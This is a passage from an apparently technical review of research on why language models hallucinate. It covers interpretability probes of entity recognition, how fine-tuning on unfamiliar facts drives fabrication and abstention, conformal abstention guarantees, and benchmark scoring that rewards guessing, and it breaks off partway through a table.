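A probe may succeed without detecting a model's awareness of its own ignorance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) can detect claims that the source text doesn't support by reading the activations of a separate observer model that is given the finished answer. This is useful for checking summaries, but any good reader could do it, so it isn't evidence that the model that wrote the answer had a signal of its own.

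### How a model recognises a name

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then studied the models with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Each part corresponds to a direction in the activations, and often to a recognisable concept.

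Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The "unknown" direction responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The autoencoders came from the base model, but the same directions affected whether the chat version declined to answer. So the base model already had a signal of unfamiliarity, and fine-tuning apparently linked it to saying "I don't know".

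Recognizing a name also affects whether the model retrieves facts about it. Attention heads are parts of the network that copy information from one token to another. Early heads gather a name into its last token, and later heads copy facts about it to the place where the answer begins. Those later heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

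Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller version of the mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the process ran roughly as follows:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, so abstaining is the default.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" ones.
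3. Other features push towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model apologises.

Features connected with Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the default, and the model outputs "Basketball". Without the conversational format, the model continued a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

A model can give a wrong answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because of the name, and they kept Haiku from declining to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku responded that it couldn't name one with confidence.

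The two groups changed these features directly:

| Model | Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown entities | Strengthen "unknown" | Abstains almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown entities | Remove "unknown" | Abstains much less often |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown entities | Strengthen "known" | Abstains slightly less often |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known" | Names a seemingly random sport, even chess |
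| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words like "Underspecified" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" | Does not abstain |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known" | Eventually abstains |

Most of these results support the causal account, which two groups reached with different models. But the Jordan result in the sixth row does not fit it, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the small Gemma. Both groups also had to make large changes. Ferrando and colleagues pushed the activations by about twice their normal size, and Lindsey and colleagues needed strengths well above the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they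 tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests a broader limit. It separates fabrications that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that don't, and argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. The Karpathy answer looks like the first kind. Gemma's account of the invented "Delta Air train crash", whose parts are all familiar, may be the same kind, although nobody has traced that answer.

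A signal would have to concern the particular fact to catch such errors. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in a small Gemma chat model, using only the questions it answered. They found a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732 and was also active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The model's activations therefore contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong, even on questions it went on to answer.

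### Do the signals work on new kinds of question?

A signal fitted to examples can fail on questions unlike those examples, even if the model can answer them correctly. A user's question may well be both unlike the examples and unfamiliar to the model.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, then tested it on arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Li and colleagues transferred their estimate between two sets of medical cases: MIMIC, where the answer is one of four diseases, and MedQA, where the answer is a free-text diagnosis. The table compares each transferred estimate with one whose training included the kind of question tested. Brier scores are comparable only within a row.

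| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, test kind included | Brier, transferred | Brier, test kind included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Trivia | LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Trivia | Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| MIMIC | MedQA | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| MedQA | MIMIC | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.167 | 0.098 |

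All five transferred estimates ranked answers better than chance, but their calibration was often poor. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The medical results help explain this. The model that Li and colleagues tested was right 81% of the time on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA, and the transferred confidence stayed close to the success rate of the cases used for training. An estimate trained on MIMIC was therefore too confident on MedQA. One trained on MedQA was too cautious on MIMIC, where its Brier score was worse than the untrained estimate's 0.124.

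More varied training helps but doesn't solve the problem. Training P(IK) on four kinds of task instead of trivia alone raised its AUROC on mathematical word problems, which were in neither training set, from 0.624 to 0.752, but its calibration error changed from underconfidence to overconfidence.

Probes transfer well to data similar to what they were trained on. In *HACK* (2025), which studies models that fabricate despite knowing the answer, the performance of probes trained on one style of prompt fell by less than 5% on another. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia also predicted success on varied sets of other factual questions. The probes in *Grounding Probes* reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on a new set of questions and answers, but did less well on dialogue and summaries. The standard cutoff for flagging an answer also became less accurate.

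*PARALLAX* found poor transfer between collections of text, and on legal text every method scored about 0.50. This may be partly due to how researchers collect examples. If they give a model prepared right and wrong answers, a probe can learn a difference between the two sets of text that is unrelated to truth. *PARALLAX* warns that such a probe can even give reversed results when the model writes its own answers.

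Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on activations. The classifier did worse even on the kind of question it was trained on, and it lost further accuracy on other kinds. With semantic entropy, though, a developer who wants a model to abstain must still choose the entropy above which it should do so, and that choice depends on the questions used to make it.

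### Why statistical guarantees weaken

Conformal methods turn any such score into a rule with a guarantee. In split conformal prediction, the usual version, a developer scores a calibration set of questions with known answers, then uses the scores to build sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) adapts the idea to a model that either gives one answer or abstains. The adapted method limits the error rate among the answers the model gives.

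For each of $K$ possible cutoffs $t$ on the uncertainty score, they count the calibration answers that fall below it, $n$, and the share of these that are wrong, $\hat R(t)$. They add a margin for the limited size of the sample:

$$B(t)=\hat R(t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

They then choose the largest cutoff at which $B(t)$ is no higher than the permitted error rate. The true error rate will be within that limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose a developer allows a 10% error rate, tries 20 cutoffs and sets $\delta$ to 0.05. If 1,000 calibration answers fall below a cutoff and 40 of them are wrong, the bound is $0.04+0.055=0.095$, and the cutoff passes. With 100 answers and four errors, the bound is 0.21, and the cutoff fails. If every cutoff fails, the method reports that the limit is unattainable.

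The proof requires the cutoffs to be fixed in advance and divides $\delta$ among them. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm instead takes its cutoffs from the calibration scores and uses the full $\delta$ for each, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

The more important condition is exchangeability. Calibration questions and new ones must come from the same mixture, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. Suppose that 20 of the developer's 1,000 accepted answers concerned obscure botanists, and that 18 of those were wrong, along with 22 of the other 980. The overall error rate is 4%, so the cutoff still passes. If botanists then recommend the service to each other until half of the accepted answers are about obscure botanists, the same model and cutoff will produce about 46% wrong answers among those accepted, and the guarantee will no longer apply because the mixture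 of questions has changed.

Even without that change, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A botanist who used the service from the start would have received wrong answers nine times out of ten, even though the rule was certified at a 10% error rate. The developer could add more questions about botanists to the calibration set, but only if someone already knows the right answers, and a set collected today can't include questions about next year's events.

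## How fine-tuning examples set the answer a model falls back on

A base model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still make up the rest of the sentence. How an assistant answers a question about that name depends heavily on its fine-tuning examples, especially those whose answers the base model didn't know. Any large set of questions and correct answers is likely to contain many such examples, and each one trains the model to give a specific answer it has no basis for.

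### The best blind guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired replies. For a familiar question, the base model already links the question to the answer, and strengthening the link lowers the loss. An unfamiliar question has no such link, but the model can still lower the loss by learning which replies are common among unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues use the term "blind guess" for the best it can do while ignoring the question. Written $G$, it is

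$$G=\arg\min_{P}\;\sum_{i\in U}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $s_i$ is the desired reply in example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is a single set of probabilities over replies, used for every question, and the best guess $G$ is the $P$ with the lowest total loss over $U$. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is $-\log P(s_i)$, and $G$ gives each reply a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples.

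Suppose a fine-tuning set asks where 100 obscure botanists studied, and the right answers are Uppsala for 50 of them, Lund for 30 and Leiden for 20. A model that can't tell the botanists apart does best by giving the three universities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 every time, for an average loss of 1.03, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. When a user asks where the botanist Torvand studied, the model will name Uppsala about half the time. If the developer had replaced all 100 answers with "I don't know", the model would do best by giving that answer every time.

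A model fine-tuned on mixed trivia probably has a separate fallback guess for each type of question. Taken literally, the formula implies that such a model would sometimes answer a question about a university with the name of a river, but models rarely do this because the wording of a question shows what type of answer it needs.

### Changing the labels on unfamiliar examples

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times, with the examples labelled in different ways. They first scored each question's unfamiliarity by giving the base model a few solved examples followed by the question. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right letter. They classed a question as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which means a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, which asks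 for short written answers, the score was the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts, and questions with more than six were classed as unfamiliar. Both cutoffs class many partly known facts as unfamiliar.

In the first MMLU run, the desired answers in the fine-tuning examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar examples kept this even spread, but half of the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. Nothing in the test questions could explain the preference for B and C, so it must come from the fine-tuning examples.

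There were three runs on TriviaQA:

| Label on familiar examples | Label on unfamiliar examples | Replies as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Right answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Right answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" on some, chosen at random | "I don't know" on some, chosen at random | No change with familiarity |

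The third run, an important control, used as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but the model's abstentions no longer depended on whether a question was familiar. A developer therefore has to attach those labels to questions that the particular model can't answer. The pattern was generally the same in reinforcement learning, where the reward determined the fallback.

These experiments used one fairly small model, and the test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, which are common in practice.

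Earlier work found a similar bias towards the fine-tuning data. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models gave rare names too often if they appeared in the fine-tuning examples, and common names too seldom if they did not appear there often enough. Beyond a certain point, the harm from this bias outweighed the benefit of fine-tuning.

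### What new facts do to old ones

Kang and colleagues studied replies to questions that a model can't answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, investigated whether unfamiliar examples also damage the facts a model already knows. They put each question to a base version of Google's PaLM 2 with ten different sets of solved examples. Each time they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the facts into four groups:

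- Highly known: the most probable answer was right all ten times.
- Maybe known: it was right some of the time.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right.

This is a much stricter test of ignorance than the one Kang and colleagues used, where a question could count as unfamiliar even if the model got five of 12 attempts right.

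Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point, by which time the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data it had memorised everything, and test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

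$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of those facts should lower accuracy by $8.3\times0.5$, or about 4.2 percentage points, which is close to the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of fact that were absent from fine-tuning, although the effects were less than half as large, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

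The harm is clearest in models fine-tuned on only one group of facts:

| Fine-tuned only on facts that were | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best stopping point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
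| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong, though it had answered these questions reliably before. The best examples to train on were the maybe-known facts, apparently because they taught the model to retrieve knowledge that it could only sometimes produce.

Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping fine-tuning early prevented most of the harm from sets that mixed known and unknown facts. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. They add that the developers of Llama 3 took these results into account by aligning its fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

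### How the model comes to neglect the name

Fine-tuning on a fact can do harm even if the fact was in the pretraining text. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed this first with small simulated models whose training data they fully controlled. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one of two sets of questions about countries, sports and occupations, one covering well-known subjects and the other obscure ones. The only answers in both sets were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". The test questions all had other answers, so repeating the fine-tuning answers could not help. Accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure ones. The gap was largest on less popular test subjects, so the results don't simply reflect a match between the training and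 test questions.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a mathematical analysis of a one-layer network, which receives a name and a token for the type of question. The network can find the answer through the name, or use the question type to produce something plausible, such as "actor" for any question about an occupation. Each training example changes how much attention the network pays to the name, and the direction of the change depends on the sign of

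$$s_{\text{rel}}-p_{\text{rel}}$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how far the information stored with the name would move the prediction towards the right answer, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measures the same for the question type. If a fact is well stored, the difference tends to be positive and attention to the name rises. If it is poorly stored, the difference can be negative and attention shifts to the question type. Because every question of that type shares the same token, the shift affects all names, including those the network knows well. The larger Llama model also paid less attention to names after fine-tuning on obscure subjects. This account supplies a mechanism for the blind guess and explains why the guess is usually of the right type.

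Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the test on newer models with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught the models about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then fine-tuned them on questions. In one version, all the questions of one type, such as those about universities, concerned people the model had never learned about. This reduced accuracy on known facts of the same type by the following proportions:

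| Model | Fall in accuracy, same type of fact | Fall in accuracy, real questions from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74% | 10% |

The larger models did no better, although Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the two largest for only one pass. This seems to conflict with the finding that stopping early prevents the harm. The results probably differ because Gekhman and colleagues included known facts alongside the unknown ones in their mixed sets. When Dang and colleagues kept some known facts of the affected type, accuracy fell slowly at first, but even a few unknown facts did severe damage once they removed all the known facts of that type.

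The damage spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on reasoning tasks that were worded like the affected one but had a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Attention to names also fell as errors increased. When Dang and colleagues restricted how much the attention layers could change, the models made fewer errors on the affected type and on Wikidata. But attention to names on the Wikidata questions fell further than it had without the restriction, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

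They also found a simple fix, which was to add known facts to the end of a training set of unknown facts, so that known facts made up 20% of the data. This brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of a model fine-tuned entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

### Longer answers

An answer of several paragraphs may contain dozens of claims, only some of them unfamiliar to the model. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human-written answer that cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a claim about brain cells. A model trained on that answer may learn to supply citations whether or not it knows any.

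Their method, UNIT, splits each fine-tuning answer into single claims and estimates how uncertain the base model is about each one. At every token $x$ of a claim, it compares the probability of alternatives that keep the meaning with the probability of those that keep or contradict it:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x)=\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning})+P(\text{contradiction})},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=1-\prod_{x}\mathrm{CCP}(x)$$

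If the base model gives "Lund" a probability of 0.3 and rival universities 0.3 in total, the ratio is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. UNIT treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar. One version removes these claims from the answers before fine-tuning, and the other keeps them but adds a closing note that lists them as uncertain.

Wu and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models for biographies and measured truthfulness as the share of claims that a fact-checking system could confirm. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more informative than a reference model's, without regard to truth. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on one full set of human-written answers, removing the unfamiliar claims raised truthfulness from 50% to 71% and lowered the informativeness score from 15.6 to 10.0 out of 100. With Qwen2.5 14B, truthfulness rose by only about five points, to 54%, and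 informativeness fell from 47.5 to 39.7. Truthfulness improved in every setting they tried, after only three passes through the data. Informativeness usually fell for Llama but often rose for Qwen.

The closing notes preserved the detail but did not identify errors well. Wu and colleagues scored the notes by averaging the share of false claims they listed and the share of true claims they left out. Guessing would score 50%, and the best result was 55%. Even the ideal cutoff on the uncertainty measure would have reached only about 66%, because a model can be confident and wrong.

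Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested for knowledge more directly. For each claim in a fine-tuning answer, they asked the base model five questions, twice each. They kept the claim if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. A second model then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with an abstention if too little was left. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on two sets of 500 subjects:

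| Subjects | Fine-tuning answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Varied topics | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Varied topics | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

Based on the shares, unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while 2,500 supported claims were also lost, which is a good trade for most purposes. On the varied topics, which the model knew better, about 1,300 unsupported claims disappeared along with 1,900 supported ones, and the model also abstained on some well-known subjects. The same treatment can therefore be worthwhile for obscure subjects but too cautious for familiar ones.

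Fine-tuning on the base model's own answers, as an earlier method called FLAME does, did not help. In biographies, 34.0% of claims were supported, slightly below the share for the original answers. The base model's own answers include its fabrications, even though they contain nothing new to it.

### Relabelling what the model does not know

Instead of removing unfamiliar examples, a developer can use them to teach abstention. The best-known version is from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*:

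1. Ask the base model every question in the fine-tuning set.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Keep the correct answer in every example, followed by a question about whether the model is sure. Add "I am sure" to the first group and "I am unsure" to the second.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
5. In use, let the model answer, then ask whether it is sure.

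R-Tuning still trains the model on answers it doesn't know. If the blind-guess account is right, the model falls back on a fabricated answer followed by a warning. The simpler alternative is to replace the unknown answers with "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues did in their second TriviaQA run.

A variant of R-Tuning sorts the questions without needing their correct answers. It asks the model each question ten times and labels the half with the most varied answers "unsure". The variant ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original method did in eight of 12 comparisons.

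*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its fine-tuning labels from the model's internal beliefs, to reduce both over-abstention and fabrication. It also describes work by other groups that train on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply admits uncertainty.

### Does the habit carry over to new questions?

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on subjects left out of fine-tuning. They scored each model by average precision, which is high when its most confident answers are right:

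| Test questions | Model | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| ParaRel (short facts) | LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| ParaRel (short facts) | LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA 3B | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| MMLU | LLaMA 7B | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| MMLU | LLaMA 13B | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, but its advantage was large only in the biggest model. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the 7B model abstained 95% to 99% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstention is a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks. The results on unanswerable questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that abstained on every question would have scored 100%.

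*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* later found clearer limits to abstention training. It trained models to abstain on questions that led to fabrications drawing on nothing they had learned about the subject. The models then abstained on only 28% of questions that led to fabrications based on real knowledge of the subject, and training on such questions directly raised the figure only to 33%. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can keep a model from abstaining even when it doesn't know the requested fact.

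A model can also depend too much on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts contained an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. This is a reason to put the instruction in the developer's message, but it also suggests that the model had learned to follow the instruction more than to recognise unanswerable questions.

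### The cost in right answers

Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling experiment shows the cost of over-abstention. They took the set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers responded to everything and was right 43.0% of the time. As shares of all test questions, the results are:

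| Fine-tuning labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed about three-fifths of the wrong answers, but also about a sixth of the right ones. The accuracy of 61.8% does not reflect this loss because it covers only the questions the model answered. Relabelling also made long training less risky. After 50 passes, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%, although the model answered slightly fewer questions.

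*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) tests for over-abstention by recording which questions a model answers correctly before the new training, then measuring how many of those it still answers correctly afterward and how many of the others it abstains on. This is a better test than the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. However, it counts lucky guesses before training as knowledge, so some apparent over-abstention is justified.

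The order of training can also affect how much ability a model loses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to abstain when they lacked knowledge and to refuse unsafe requests. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, while teaching abstention first largely avoided these losses.

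Relabelling also has to be repeated for each base model, because the labels record which questions one model could answer when it was tested. If a developer reused old labels for a model pretrained on more text, some of the examples would train it to say "I don't know" about facts it had learned from the extra text. Thorough checking takes a lot of compute, and Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions.

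## How scoring and reinforcement learning reward guessing

Fine-tuning gives a model example replies to imitate, whereas tests and reinforcement learning score the replies it produces. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false statements likely even when the training text contains no errors. They say later training doesn't remove them all, partly because the usual tests favour models that guess.

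### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a pretraining text states botanists' birthdays ten times: six times for Linnaeus, twice for Joseph Banks and once each for two obscure collectors. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, concern someone whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of the birthday statements in more text of the same kind would concern people missing from the original ten. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess the missing ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

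A base model could avoid the errors by never giving a date for an unfamiliar name. But pretraining pushes it to match its text, and a writer who knows an obscure person's birthday simply states it. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training statements that answer a question found only once in the text, and $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. Statements that the model rates as likely make up some share of its output and some share of the real text, and $\delta$ is the gap between those two shares.

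"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The example omits the bound's correction terms, which can be large. With $\delta=0$, they lower the bound to 7.7% for a million training statements and 18.0% for 100 million.

The birthday result is a special case of a broader one, which says that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. To show this, Kalai and colleagues mix true statements from the training text with an equal share of randomly chosen false ones. They then use the base model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ now counts all the false ones, then

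$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{classifier}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Both kinds of classifier mistake lead to false output. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a fairly high probability, so the model will write that statement fairly often. Rejected true statements lead to false output because a calibrated model gives the rejected statements, as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text. The true ones can account for only a little of that probability, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

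This explains why base models rarely misspell words but often invent dates. Spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. How often a fact appears doesn't explain every error. Models are notorious for fabricating references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. The newer version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the network may be a poor way to store titles. A similar problem affects counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP". A related reasoning model, which spells the word out first, counts reliably.

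The newer version also concludes that adding text in which people appropriately admit ignorance would not be enough to teach a base model to do the same. The people in the text say "I don't know" about what they themselves don't know, which is different from what the model has failed to learn.

### Does this make fabrication inevitable?

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, was less clearly about truth because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, it defined a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The earlier version also covered only text written without a prompt. The 2025 theory separates valid statements from errors, and adds prompts and abstention. It still assumes error-free training text, but errors in that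 text would presumably cause more errors in the model's output.

Kalai and colleagues dispute others' claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They say the bound applies only to models that match their training text. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. OpenAI's post about the research, *why language models hallucinate*, also says that models can abstain when uncertain.

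This reply implies that a model that never fabricates must be badly calibrated, in the sense that it doesn't match the training text. The confidence it states could still be accurate.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a 1% chance beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an abstention could score 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

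The 2026 version shows how this can distort a comparison. Two OpenAI models answered the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction never to abstain:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
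| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When neither model was told to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but also nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. o4-mini had therefore scored higher because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose, so guessing persists. This is plausible, but they show that the incentive exists without measuring how much of any model's guessing comes from it.

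### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it with the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. Answering is then worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>t$$

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and the 2026 version uses this form because it is easier to explain.

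Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how researchers apply it to language models. One is to tell the model the penalty, so that a single model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't. The other is to add the penalty to benchmarks that developers already care about, because, they argue, a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh many popular tests that reward guessing. Reporting calibration error isn't enough either, because a model that got everything wrong with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

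They tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. The table shows results when the prompt did not mention scoring. Net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Net score, no safeguard | Net score, safeguard |
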